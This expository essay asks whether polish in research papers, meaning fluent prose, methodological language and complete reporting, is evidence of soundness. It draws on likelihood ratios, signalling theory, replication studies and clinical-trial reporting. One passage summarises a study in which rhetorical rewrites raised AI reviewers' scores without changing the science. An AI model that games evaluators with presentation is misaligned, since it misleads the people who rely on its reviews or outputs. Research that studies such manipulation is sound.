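# When methodological polish is evidence of good research, and when it stops being evidence

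## What polish is and when it counts as evidence

Methodological polish is the set of visible marks that careful research tends to leave on a document: clear prose, a standard structure, technical vocabulary, precise figures, complete reporting. People who depend on research use these marks to judge work that they have no time to check. A doctor or a civil servant may have one hour for a paper that would take a month to check properly, because checking means obtaining the data, rerunning the analysis and following each claim back to whatever supports it. An hour is enough to see how well the authors write and whether they sound like people who know statistics. From that the reader has to guess at correctness: whether the authors did the work as they describe it, and whether their conclusions follow and hold up. (Correctness is separate from importance and novelty. Plenty of correct papers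 are dull.)

Official reviewers don't spend a month on a paper either. The median time for a first review was 4 hours in the survey behind *Scientific sinkhole*, and *Inside The Unjournal* (Reinstein, 2025) reports a median of 8 hours among evaluators for The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of papers. Some journals also employ a data editor for a longer check, verifying that a paper's data and code produce the published results. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) gives a time of weeks to months for that job, but in a comparison that favours the paper's own automated replacement.

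AI agents have started to reduce the time it takes to replicate a paper. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026), agents replicated four computational papers three times each, taking between 1.2 and 13 hours per run. Those papers were entirely computational, though. Nobody can rerun a clinical trial that way, and the data or code needed to check a paper is often missing. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), researchers in SCORE, a large programme that tested published claims in the social and behavioural sciences, found available data for only 24% of 600 papers. When both the original data and code were available, 91% of the papers they tested reproduced at least approximately.

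Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, attributes much of the work of checking research to the form of the paper. An author has a web of claims, evidence and assumptions in mind and turns it into prose that reads well from start to finish. Every reader who wants to check the argument has to rebuild the web for themselves. A reviewer can often make a first guess at novelty or significance from the abstract, a figure and some knowledge of the field. Judging validity, Ma's word for whether the evidence and reasoning support the claims, usually requires rebuilding the web, and readers without time for that fall back on polish.

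### Four layers of polish

The word "polish" covers four different things: fluent prose, methodological language, complete reporting and real safeguards. A paper can have the first three and still lack the safeguards, which are what protect its result from error.

Fluent prose is the easiest kind of polish to recognize. The sentences are clear, the sections come in the expected order, and the argument is easy to follow. When authors wrote without machine help, writing clearly about a subject took some understanding of it. But clear writing doesn't show that the measurements are sound.

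Methodological register is language that suggests competent method, such as named tests, sample sizes, confidence intervals and caveats. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) gives an example of an impossible result reported in perfect register. An analyst estimates customer retention from a sample of 2,400 and reports a 95% confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data, of 74.97% to 75.03%. For a proportion near 75%, the standard error at that sample size is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400), or about 0.9 percentage points, so a valid interval would be roughly 3.5 points wide. The analyst's is 0.06 points wide, nearly sixty times too narrow. Checking this takes a minute, but nothing in the analyst's wording prompts a reader to do it. In the paper's experiments, language models gave such figures nearly as much weight as valid ones.

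A complete report contains everything a reader needs to judge the work. For randomized trials the standard is CONSORT, a 30-item checklist that covers, among other things, how the researchers chose the sample size, who generated the random sequence and how many participants dropped out. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, warn readers against using it as a measure of quality. *A tutorial on methodological studies* gives the example of a trial in which patients and doctors know who is getting the treatment, which may put it at risk of bias. If the report discloses this, the reporting is adequate, but the risk remains. Williams (2010), in *Cars, CONSORT 2010, and Clinical Practice*, sorts trials by the quality of the study and the quality of the report, and sees some value even in a flawed trial with a clear report, because readers can see the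 flaw. When the report is poor, readers can't tell good trials from bad ones. Complete reporting therefore helps mostly by making research easier to check, which doesn't help readers who never check it.

Safeguards are steps in the research that prevent particular kinds of error. Randomization assigns patients to a treatment by chance, so a doctor cannot steer the healthier ones towards it. In preregistration, researchers publicly record their planned outcomes and analysis before they see the data, which makes it harder to pick the best-looking result afterwards. A reader of the finished paper sees only a description of these safeguards, and that description can be false.

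Wu, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Randomized trials published in some Chinese journals*, measured how often a claim of randomization was false. They collected trials described as randomized, covering 20 common diseases, and telephoned the authors to ask how they had assigned patients. Of the 2,235 trials whose authors answered, 207 (9.3%) had used an accepted method. The other claims mostly reflected misunderstanding rather than deceit. 1,913 authors did not fully understand what randomization requires, while 115 understood it well but still called their trials randomized.

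### The likelihood ratio

How strongly polish counts as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio: how much more often polish appears in sound work than in unsound work. The general principle is the law of likelihood. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* has it, an observation supports one hypothesis over a rival if and only if the observation is more probable under that hypothesis, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strong the support is. (There are dissenters, as the title of *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) makes plain, but the arithmetic below does not depend on that quarrel.)

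Take 100 papers, of which 60 are sound. Suppose that 80% of the sound papers are polished and 40% of the unsound ones.

| | Sound | Unsound | Total | Share that is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished | 48 | 16 | 64 | 75% |
| Unpolished | 12 | 24 | 36 | 33% |
| All papers | 60 | 40 | 100 | 60% |

The likelihood ratio is 80/40, or 2. Multiplying the odds before seeing the polish by this ratio gives the odds after seeing it. The odds start at 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, and double to 3 to 1, which is the 75% in the table. Polish is therefore some evidence of soundness here, although a quarter of the polished papers are still unsound. Lack of polish is stronger evidence that a paper is unsound, because unsound papers are three times as likely as sound ones to be unpolished. An unpolished paper has only a one-in-three chance of being sound.

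If every author has a good writing tool, and 95% of both sound and unsound papers are polished as a result, there will be 57 polished sound papers and 38 polished unsound ones. A polished paper then has a 57 in 95, or 60%, chance of being sound, which is the same as the reader's starting estimate. The ratio has fallen to 1, so readers can no longer use polish to distinguish sound papers from unsound ones, even though the sound papers are no worse than before and more of them are polished.

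The 60 is a made-up number. For comparison, SCORE's researchers tried to replicate findings from 164 papers with new data, and 49% of the papers replicated on the most common criterion. That is not quite the share of sound papers, because a sound study can fail to replicate by chance. If 49% were the share, a ratio of 2 would raise the probability that a polished paper is sound to only about 66%.

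Likelihood ratios have rarely been measured, because someone first has to establish which papers are unsound. *Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall, 2024) uses trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* over about a year, which the journal had investigated, in many cases by checking individual patients' records. Of 209 trials, 35 had problems serious enough to warrant retraction if published. Preregistration had a likelihood ratio of about 1, since 94% of those 35 trials were preregistered and so were 93% of the other 174, though most readers would take it as a sign of care. Comparing the registration with the manuscript distinguished the groups slightly better. The main outcome matched in 82% of the other trials and 69% of the bad ones, a ratio of about 1.2, though the difference could be chance. The journal had patient-level data for all 35 bad trials but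 none for 71 of the 209, so a few bad trials may be undetected among the 174.

### Whose polish it is

The likelihood ratio for polish depends on the population of authors and how they produce papers, so it can't be determined from the text alone. Suppose two identical, polished manuscripts come from different fields, and 60% of papers in each field are sound. In the first field, 80% of sound papers and 40% of unsound papers are polished, so the manuscript is sound with probability 75%. In the second, 95% of both sound and unsound papers are polished, so the probability stays at 60%. A reader who sees equal numbers of papers from both fields, and doesn't know which one a manuscript came from, should put the probability at about 66%.

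*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that complex writing was generally associated with scientific merit, but with lower peer-judged merit in papers written with a language model's help. Peer-judged merit is a looser standard than correctness. Still, a feature that counts in a paper's favour in one group of papers can count against it in another, and a reader who doesn't know how a paper was written can't tell which way to adjust their judgment.

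How often the word "randomized" was accurate also varied with where a trial came from. Wu and colleagues found proper randomization in 18.7% of the self-described randomized trials from university hospitals, 11.8% of those from other top-grade hospitals and 1.3% of those from lower-grade ones, counting trials whose authors they could not reach as failures. The trials that companies needed for a drug licence were all genuine, and the Chinese drug regulator had to approve those before they could start. These percentages reflect both the likelihood ratio and how much sound work each group did, and the interviews cannot separate the two. The distinction hardly matters to a reader in a hurry, because knowing where a trial came from and who had reviewed it beforehand was far more informative than the word "randomized".

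### Proxies and reviewers

Polish is a proxy, an observable feature that people use in place of something harder to observe. Optimization pressure is any process that pushes work towards a higher score on a proxy, whether by selecting the best-scoring drafts, rewriting drafts, or training a system on the scores. Under Goodhart's law, a proxy tends to lose its link with the goal once people use it as a target. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, point out that stronger papers are often more polished, so comparing existing papers cannot show the effect of presentation alone. They instructed language models to rewrite 120 conference submissions without changing the science. Putting more emphasis on the comparisons already in the paper raised AI reviewers' overall scores by up to 0.93 points, depending on which models did the rewriting and reviewing.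 Other rewrites did little, and some lowered the score.

In science, much of this pressure comes through peer review, in which a journal or conference uses reports from other specialists to decide whether to publish a manuscript. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarizes the literature as showing that human reviewers catch fewer errors than people assume and agree only weakly about the same manuscript. Reviewers are also short of time. AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before.

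An AI reviewer is a language model, usually with other software around it, that reads a manuscript and writes a report on it, gives it a score, or both. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI reviewer that AAAI ran on all 22,977 papers in full review. The run took less than a day and cost less than a dollar a paper. The system examined each paper in separate stages for story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to test the mathematics and search the web for earlier work, and it criticized its own draft before finishing. It gave no scores and replaced no human reviewers. Other AI reviews are submitted without disclosure. Ma cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21% of the reviews at one major AI conference.

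The quality of AI reviews is disputed. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews of 124 papers with reviews by well-paid human experts, and the AI reviews did better on every criterion measured. Former journal editors who judged a sample of the pairs preferred the AI review 87% of the time, according to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*. The bioinformatician Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that editors who have not read the papers closely cannot judge how deep a review goes, and that no study has yet tested AI reviews in the ordinary review cycle, where authors must answer every point. If he is right about the editors, a review can look careful to them without being careful, which is the same problem that polish poses in papers.

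There are three main views on how a reader with only an hour should treat polish. The first is that deferring to it is rational, because sound work is still more polished than unsound work and nobody can check everything. The second is that readers should now ignore it, because text from AI agents "decouples the apparent quality of a paper from the depth of the underlying work", as *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) puts it. The third is that its weight should depend on how the authors achieved it, so the same clean manuscript deserves more trust if it came from a process that rewards being right than from one that rewards pleasing reviewers.

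## The case for deferring to polish

Readers who don't trust polish rarely check the paper instead. According to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*, scientists produced just under 4 million publications in 2000 and over 10 million in 2024, and the pool of reviewers has not kept pace. A civil servant who needs ten studies for a briefing can't spend a month checking each one. She can pick ten at random, pick the ten that look most careful, or write the briefing without any research. If polish is even slightly more common in sound papers than in unsound ones, the careful-looking ten will on average contain more sound papers than the random ten, and picking them takes only a few minutes.

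This argument works for any likelihood ratio above 1, so it is hard to refute but rather weak. It holds whether the civil servant gains two extra sound papers in ten or two in a thousand. For deference to be worth much, there should be some reason why sound work is more polished, and some evidence in the record that it is.

### Care, and the cost of detail

The obvious reason to defer to polish is that careful researchers tend to produce both good prose and good analysis, even if the first doesn't cause the second. The habits that make a researcher search a data file for duplicated rows also make them check that the figures in the abstract match those in the results. Enough time and a supervisor who reads drafts help with both. The link is loose, because people don't take equal care over everything. An excellent analyst writing in a third language may produce clumsy paragraphs, and an author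 with a deadline may take hours from the analysis to work on the introduction.

Detail is also easier to write when it is true. A researcher who randomized patients can report in ten minutes who generated the random sequence and how many people dropped out. A researcher who didn't has to omit these details or invent them, and invented details have to be consistent. For example, the number of dropouts must match the difference between the patients enrolled and the patients analyzed, in every table and for every outcome. Detail is therefore a costly signal, meaning one that is harder to produce when the underlying quality is missing.

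Michael Spence worked out when such a difference in cost lets an outsider tell two groups apart in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers in his model can't observe how productive applicants are, but they can see how much education they have. Less productive workers are worth 1 to an employer and more productive workers are worth 2. A unit of education costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker ½, and it doesn't make either more productive. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y units of education and 1 to everybody else. A less productive worker ends up with 2 − y by getting the education and 1 by skipping it, so skips it if y is above 1. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − y/2 by getting it and 1 by skipping it, so gets it if y is below 2. If y is between 1 and 2, education therefore identifies the more productive workers perfectly.

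The same condition applies to papers. Let B be what an author gains when readers take a paper for sound, and let C(sound) and C(unsound) be what polish costs the authors of sound and unsound work. The groups separate when

C(sound) < B < C(unsound)

Polish separates honest authors from fakers only when a publication is worth more than the effort of writing an honest methods section but less than the effort of faking one. Suppose an honest section takes an hour to write and a convincing fake takes forty. If a publication is worth thirty hours of work to its author, only honest authors will write the section. If it is worth three hundred, because a job depends on it, fakers will write one too, and the likelihood ratio is 1, so polish is no evidence of honesty. If it is worth less than an hour, nobody will bother. In practice, authors differ in what they stand to gain and in how well they can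 fake, so the groups overlap and the signal is imperfect.

How well deferring to polish works also depends on the kind of polish. Clear prose takes a fluent writer about the same effort whether or not the data are any good, so as a signal it gives little reason to trust the research. Detailed reporting is a better signal, and sharing data and code should be better still, since readers can use them to catch a fake. The Center for Open Science reports that SCORE's reproduction rate was 91% with shared data and code, but 38% where researchers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Some of that gap must come from the rebuilding, though, because a team that guesses wrong about a missing step will get a different answer even from a flawless paper.

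The signalling argument also depends on authors knowing whether their work is sound. Most of the Chinese trialists whom Wu and colleagues telephoned had misunderstood randomization. They had no reason to avoid the word "randomized", because they believed it described what they had done.

### Fluency as a cue to truth

A more general defence of deference comes from psychology. People are more likely to believe a statement that is easy to take in. In one experiment, participants more often accepted statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" when the words stood out more from the background. In another, participants judged rhyming aphorisms truer than non-rhyming versions. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency and have often treated its effect on belief as a bias. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, argue that relying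 on fluency to judge truth is reasonable. They use the philosopher Alvin Goldman's standard, by which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces true beliefs more often than chance would.

Their main case is repetition, because people process a statement more easily once they have met it before. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a fluent statement is true is

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) / [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

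Reber and Unkelbach consider only statements that a person has already met, and they assume that repetition makes true and false ones equally fluent. P(fluent | true) then equals P(fluent | false), both cancel, and what remains is

P(true | fluent) = P(true)

So a fluent statement is more likely true than false as long as the person has met more truths than falsehoods.

How often would someone who relies on fluency be right? People don't believe every fluent statement. In an experiment with 71 students, participants accepted about 60% of the statements that they had seen before. Reber and Unkelbach combine this with an illustrative figure, that 90% of fluent statements are in fact true. Out of 100 fluent statements, people would then correctly accept 54 of the 90 true ones and correctly reject 4 of the 10 false ones:

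0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58

An accuracy of 58% is better than chance, so the use of fluency passes Goldman's test.

P(fluent | true) and P(fluent | false) cancel because the argument assumes they are equal, which makes their ratio, the likelihood ratio, 1. Fluent statements are true 90% of the time in this example because 90% of all the statements are. Someone who accepted 60% of statements at random and rejected the rest would also be right 58% of the time, and someone who accepted everything would be right 90% of the time. The argument therefore supports trusting statements in general, but gives no reason to trust a fluent statement more than a clumsy one.

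One of the paper's reviewers suggested a calculation in which fluency does help distinguish true statements from false ones. Suppose that only one in 1,000 of all possible statements is true, and that a third of the true ones are fluent but only one in 1,000 of the false ones. The likelihood ratio is then 333, yet a fluent statement is still three times as likely to be false as true. Reber and Unkelbach answer that people judge the statements they actually meet, which are mostly true. That is fair, but the two calculations show that the strength of fluency as evidence has little to do with whether believing fluent statements is usually right. With Reber and Unkelbach's numbers, fluency is worthless as evidence, yet believing fluent statements is nearly always right because most statements are true.

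Reber and Unkelbach have reasons to expect true statements to be more fluent, although the calculation doesn't use them. The height of the Cheops pyramid has one true value and countless false ones, so people should hear the true one more often. True statements also fit together, and people process coherent material more easily. Both points suit encyclopedia facts better than research. A new finding has appeared in only one paper, so how often it is repeated can't yet help people tell whether it is true.

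The assumption that most statements are true is also doubtful for research. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) reports SCORE's attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers. Of these claims, 151 (55%) replicated, or 49% when each paper counts equally. The typical replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect of the original size, so small samples don't explain the failures. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Other definitions of success gave rates from 29% to 75%, so the base rate is uncertain. Replacing 90% with 49% in Reber and Unkelbach's calculation lowers the accuracy from 58% to just under 50%.

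All 164 papers came from well-known journals, so they were presumably fairly polished. A reader who believed all of them would have been right about half the time. The case for deferring to polish therefore depends on whether it distinguishes the papers that held up from those that didn't.

Another point in favour of fluency is that people seem to learn when to trust it. After Unkelbach showed participants a series of statements in which all the easily legible ones were false, they were more inclined to believe statements that were hard to read. Readers of research could presumably adjust in the same way if they learned which of the papers they had trusted were wrong, but few ever find out. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has also argued that a feeling of clarity can lead people to stop investigating.

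### The language of replicable studies

In *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science*, Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues (2024) tested whether the writing in a paper helps distinguish studies that replicate from those that don't. They collected 299 studies from psychology and behavioural economics that other teams had tried to replicate, 42% of them successfully. They trained statistical models on four-fifths of the studies and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating this for 10,000 random splits. Some models used only facts about the article, such as its keywords, sample size, p-value, citation count and number of authors, while others also used its text.

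Models were scored by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random study that replicated above a random study that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The facts alone gave 0.696, and adding the text that described the study raised this to 0.725. This gain is small, and it is not entirely dependable because the model with the text did better in 70% of the splits. The text alone predicted about as well as the facts did, with style measures reaching 0.683 and a numerical summary of the words reaching 0.703. Abstracts added nothing to the facts, perhaps because journals have strict rules for writing them.

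Herzenstein and colleagues also trained their models on articles from before 2012 and tested them on later ones, where the text raised the score from 0.673 to 0.820. The test included only 63 studies, so the exact size of the increase doesn't mean much, but what the models learned from older papers evidently carried over to newer ones.

Most of the style measures count words from ready-made lists. These are the main features that went with success and failure after allowing for the facts about the article:

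| More common in studies that replicated | More common in studies that failed |
|---|---|
| Quantifiers ("each", "more", "both") | Abstract, vague wording |
| Numbers | Positive words ("strong", "important") |
| Prepositions and longer sentences | "We" and "our" |
| Words of certainty ("all", "total") | Future tense ("will", "expected") |
| Present tense | A story that builds tension and then resolves it |

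Many of these links are weak individually. With around sixty features tested, about three should pass the usual threshold for statistical significance by luck, and eight did. The researchers also did not preregister the study. The overall improvement in prediction is better evidence than any single row of the table.

If the pattern is right, it supports deferring to some kinds of polish and counts against deferring to others. A complete report contains numbers and quantifiers. An upbeat tone and a satisfying story make a paper more pleasant to read, but they were associated with failure. Long sentences full of prepositions are not especially easy to read, yet they were associated with success here, much as complex writing was associated with merit in human-written preprints. A reader who trusts papers because they read smoothly could end up preferring the wrong ones.

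Herzenstein and colleagues think that authors have a hunch about which of their studies are solid, and that it shows in their choice of words. Six of the articles contained both a study that replicated and one that failed, so comparing the two holds the authors and most of the subject matter constant. Of the 26 style features that differed noticeably within these articles, 20 differed in the same direction as in the full set. But the studies that replicated also had lower p-values and larger effects, so the authors may have had no hunch and written differently because they had stronger results to report.

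Experts appear to notice the same features. For 99 of the studies, specialists had traded contracts on the outcome before anyone ran the replication, so the market price serves as an estimate of each study's chance of replicating. The models' predictions correlated more strongly with these prices when the models used the text (0.61) than when they didn't (0.51).

### Cues and causes

One objection to all such models is that style doesn't affect whether a finding is true. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, raised it against an earlier model, which other researchers had trained on 388 replicated studies and used to score more than 14,000 psychology papers. They found that the training data contained duplicate papers and that the model's scores varied with language style and other variables that don't cause replicability. They thought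 this undermined the model's implications for psychology as a whole.

The duplicates are a real fault. The complaint about style matters less to a reader in a hurry, because a cue can be useful even if it doesn't cause what it indicates. In a well-known example that Reber and Unkelbach discuss, German students did better than American students when asked whether San Diego or San Antonio has more people, many of them because they had heard only of San Diego. Being famous in Germany doesn't increase a city's population, but larger cities appear in foreign newspapers more often, and people recognize names they have read. The students could use recognition as a guide without knowing any of this.

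The example also shows where such cues fail. People have heard of Chernobyl because of a nuclear accident, and those who know that stop treating its familiarity as a sign of size. Style can fail as a cue in the same way if something other than sound research starts to produce it. Herzenstein and colleagues suggest that reviewers could use their results to request more detail when a manuscript is vague. That would be sensible, but an author who complies will have a paper that resembles the replicable ones, with the same data as before. Herzenstein and colleagues also warn that the pattern may change once people know about it. So the reply to Mottelson and Kontogiorgos holds for someone who only observes how authors write, but not for an editor who rewards authors for writing that way.

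### How well people and machines predicted replication

SCORE collected human forecasts on a much larger scale. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) describes two teams that assessed 3,000 papers. Participants in Replication Markets answered surveys and traded assets whose value depended on replication results. In repliCATS, groups discussed a paper and then gave estimates, which the team combined mathematically. Both teams had a median AUC of 0.76 when their forecasts were compared with the results of 37 high-powered replications. Replication Markets classified 73% of the claims correctly and repliCATS 68%.

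Earlier forecasts had done about as well. *Predicting replicability* (Twardy, 2021) summarizes a pooled analysis of four market studies, in which the markets correctly predicted 73% of 103 replication outcomes. Twardy expected that 80% to 90% was achievable, partly because the traders had never had any feedback. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) also found that forecasts had some predictive ability, but concluded that running a replication is much more informative.

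Accuracy figures like these overstate forecasters' skill when most replications fail, because someone can score well by always predicting failure, without reading anything. Replication Index's *Prediction Markets of Replicability* reanalyses the markets for one large psychology project and finds that they did not significantly beat that strategy. The post recommends a simpler filter that counts a result as significant only if its p-value is below 0.005. Twardy likewise notes that p-values predicted replication in the pooled data. Forecasters had access to statistics as well as prose, so an unknown part of their success has nothing to do with polish.

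Machines did worse. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes three AI systems built for SCORE, with methods ranging from simulated prediction markets to an analysis of the structure of a paper's arguments. The systems imitated expert assessments to a modest degree but failed to tell replicable claims from non-replicable ones. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) compares the human and machine predictions with the replication results and reports a median correlation of 0.23. Other possible indicators of credibility had a median absolute correlation of only 0.08 with the various measures of whether a result could be repeated.

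The Center for Open Science then held a public competition to predict which claims would replicate. Teams received the results of earlier replications and information about a new set of claims, and estimated each new claim's probability of replicating. The organizers graded them by Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. In the first round, none of the ten teams beat 0.25. In the second, when teams could train on the first round's outcomes, all fifteen did. The median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66, according to *Predicting Replicability Challenge*.

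The final round used claims from a different project, on health behaviour. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that only eight of fifteen teams beat the baseline. Even so, 61% of the claims in the top fifth of the teams' ratings replicated, compared with 29% in the bottom fifth. The test covered just 41 claims, and the overall replication rate was lower than in the rounds the teams had trained on.

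These results are evidence against a universal style of sound research that any model could learn. Herzenstein and colleagues worked mostly with psychology papers from a handful of replication projects. SCORE's claims came from business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology, and good writing may look quite different across these fields. The improvement after the first round suggests that seeing which papers from the same population held up helps a great deal. Human readers who know a field well may have similar knowledge that a civil servant reading outside her subject lacks.

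### Reports and conduct in clinical trials

A failed replication doesn't show that anyone did poor work. Clinical trials let us compare a report more closely with what the researchers did, because trials have specific safeguards and written protocols.

*Quality of reporting of randomized trials as a measure of methodologic quality* (Huwiler-Müntener, Jüni and colleagues, 2002) scored 60 reports of placebo-controlled trials on a 25-item scale based on CONSORT. It also checked the trials for safeguards, including blinding, which keeps people from knowing who is getting the treatment, and intention-to-treat analysis, which counts every patient in the group they were randomly assigned to. Of the 18 best-reported trials, 89% had adequate blinding and 72% used intention-to-treat analysis. Among the 23 worst-reported, the figures were 70% and 39%. Being among the best-reported had a likelihood ratio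 of about 2 for intention-to-treat analysis, since 13 of the 33 trials that used it were in that group, compared with 5 of the 27 that didn't.

That figure probably overstates the link between good reporting and good conduct. The researchers judged the safeguards from the published reports, so a well-run trial with a vague report could look badly run. Of the 27 trials without a clear intention-to-treat analysis, 14 had definitely analysed patients some other way. Those 14 had a median reporting score of 14.5, compared with 15.0 for the 33 trials that used intention-to-treat analysis, a difference well within what chance could produce. Most of the apparent link seems to come from the trials whose reports were too vague to classify.

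Soares, Daniels and colleagues (2004), in *Bad reporting does not mean bad methods for randomised trials*, avoided this problem by going back to the protocols. They studied 56 cancer trials by the Radiation Therapy Oncology Group, a large cooperative network in the United States and Canada, and had the group's statistical office verify what had been done. Some of the 58 papers from these trials left out nearly everything:

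| Safeguard | Papers whose trial had it | Papers that reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation concealment | 58 | 24 |
| Advance calculation of sample size | 44 | 9 |
| Intention-to-treat analysis | 48 | 40 |

Allocation concealment means that the doctor enrolling a patient cannot know in advance which treatment comes next. A reader who rejected every paper that didn't describe it would have wrongly rejected 34 of the 58 papers. Mhaskar, Djulbegovic and colleagues (2012), in *Published methodological quality of randomized controlled trials*, found the same thing in 429 trials by eight such cooperative groups. They also found that the size of a treatment's reported effect varied with how well the paper described concealment and blinding, but not with the actual quality of the trial. Reviewers who judge trials by their reports could therefore reach false conclusions about how bias affects results.

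These groups are not typical. Their protocols went through several rounds of review before any patient enrolled, and Handoll (2004), in *Quality of randomised controlled trials*, objected that such an established and motivated group was likely to run its trials well. Soares and colleagues themselves mention a 1986 study of 63 breast cancer trials that questioned the principal investigators and concluded the opposite, that faulty reports did reflect faulty methods. When nearly every trial in a group is sound, a poor report is unlikely to indicate a bad trial. The Chinese trials that Wu and colleagues checked are at the other extreme. Their reports claimed a safeguard, but in more than nine cases out of ten the researchers had not used it.

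### How strong the link was

We can convert the AUC figures into rough likelihood ratios if we assume that the scores of studies that replicate and studies that don't form two bell curves of equal width, and that a reader trusts every paper scoring above the midpoint between them. For writing style alone, an AUC of 0.683 then means that the reader trusts 63% of the studies that replicate and 37% of those that don't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.7. The last column uses the 49% replication rate among SCORE papers as its starting probability.

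| Basis of the prediction | AUC | Likelihood ratio | Chance of replicating after a good score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style alone | 0.683 | 1.7 | 62% |
| Facts about the article | 0.696 | 1.8 | 63% |
| Facts and full text of the study | 0.725 | 2.0 | 65% |
| Human forecasters in SCORE | 0.76 | 2.2 | 68% |
| Competition teams, first round | 0.53 | 1.1 | 51% |
| Competition teams, second round | 0.66 | 1.6 | 61% |

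If these numbers applied to the civil servant's pile, about six in ten of the findings she chose by style would replicate, compared with five in ten if she chose at random. That improvement is worth a few minutes of her time. She could expect little more, because the style score comes from a model trained on hundreds of known outcomes, and her own sense of which papers are careful has had no such training. She might easily count a confident story and an upbeat tone in a paper's favor, although both were associated with findings that failed to replicate.

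Much of the gain is also available from the facts about an article. Adding its text raises the ratio only from 1.8 to 2.0, a factor of 1.1. A reader who has already spent a minute or two looking at the p-value and the sample size has little more to learn from the prose. Deference was therefore a reasonable habit in ordinary social science, but it was a weak substitute for checking and was most defensible when based on concrete detail. All the studies behind the table were done before language models could write a paper.

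## The case for ignoring polish

In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, argues that AI has broken the link between good writing and good research. Kostakos wants peer reviewers to almost entirely stop judging the writing.

### Writing as proof of work

In computing, a proof of work is a result that nobody can produce without effort, so having one shows that someone made the effort. Kostakos thinks a polished manuscript used to work the same way. It took months to write, and reviewers treated clear prose as a sign of clear thought and a thorough description as a sign of a thorough method. In his view, this was harmless as long as writing well took a lot of effort. Now that language models can produce competent academic prose on demand, reviewers have to assume that every submission is well written, and neither length nor style separates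 good work from bad. In terms of Spence's model, faking a methods section now takes about as little effort as writing an honest one, so there is no longer a value of publication at which only honest authors would find the effort worthwhile.

Kostakos also argues that one author can generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a conference subcommittee can read in a review cycle, so he expects AI to end up both writing and reviewing papers. He sees some good in this, because models could extend and rerun each other's work faster than people can. But energy and computing power are finite, so somebody has to decide which studies are worth running, and he wants human reviewers to do that.

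Kostakos proposes that a submission consist of a 1,500-word brief, which presents the idea and argues for its value, and an appendix of any length, which holds the procedures, data, analyses and references. People would review only the brief, asking whether the pursuit is worthwhile, whether the approach is convincing and whether the likely gains justify the effort. Language models would check the appendix by recomputing the statistics, rerunning the code and querying the data again, and reviewers would see the resulting checklist beside the brief. A paper would have to pass both tests. Machine learning conferences already combine short page limits with unlimited appendices, but Kostakos thinks their reviewing crisis may be the worst of all, because they shortened the text without changing what reviewers do with it.

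He calls the paper a provocation. It cites no sources, and he discloses that a language model drafted parts of it. Under his rule, the use of a model shouldn't matter.

Reviewers might reward a good sales pitch. Kostakos answers that a seductive brief will fail if its claims can't be traced to a sound appendix. That addresses false claims, but a brief can also oversell a result that is true and minor, and good prose surely helps when reviewers are asked whether an approach is "convincing". Li and colleagues raised AI reviewers' scores by changing a paper's emphasis without changing the science. Human reviewers of briefs might be harder to sway, but they would still be judging 1,500 words of writing.

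Kostakos also assumes that people are better than machines at judging what is worth doing. But Times Higher Education reports that AI reviews outscored human ones on "theory & idea" and "framing", among other areas, in King and Worthington's comparison. Kostakos grants that a model might choose a field's goals as rationally as people do, but he thinks the choice belongs to those who have to live with the outcome. King similarly asks whether OpenAI and Anthropic should be deciding what good science is.

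### Polished mediocrity

*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* discusses research in which a person sets the direction and AI agents do most of the searching, coding and drafting. A rough draft used to give readers some idea of how much effort had gone into a project, but agents write fluently by default, so a hasty study with thin results can read as confidently as a real contribution. The article calls this "polished mediocrity" and recommends training reviewers to judge the depth of a contribution instead of its presentation. It is a perspective piece with no data of its own on how common the problem is.

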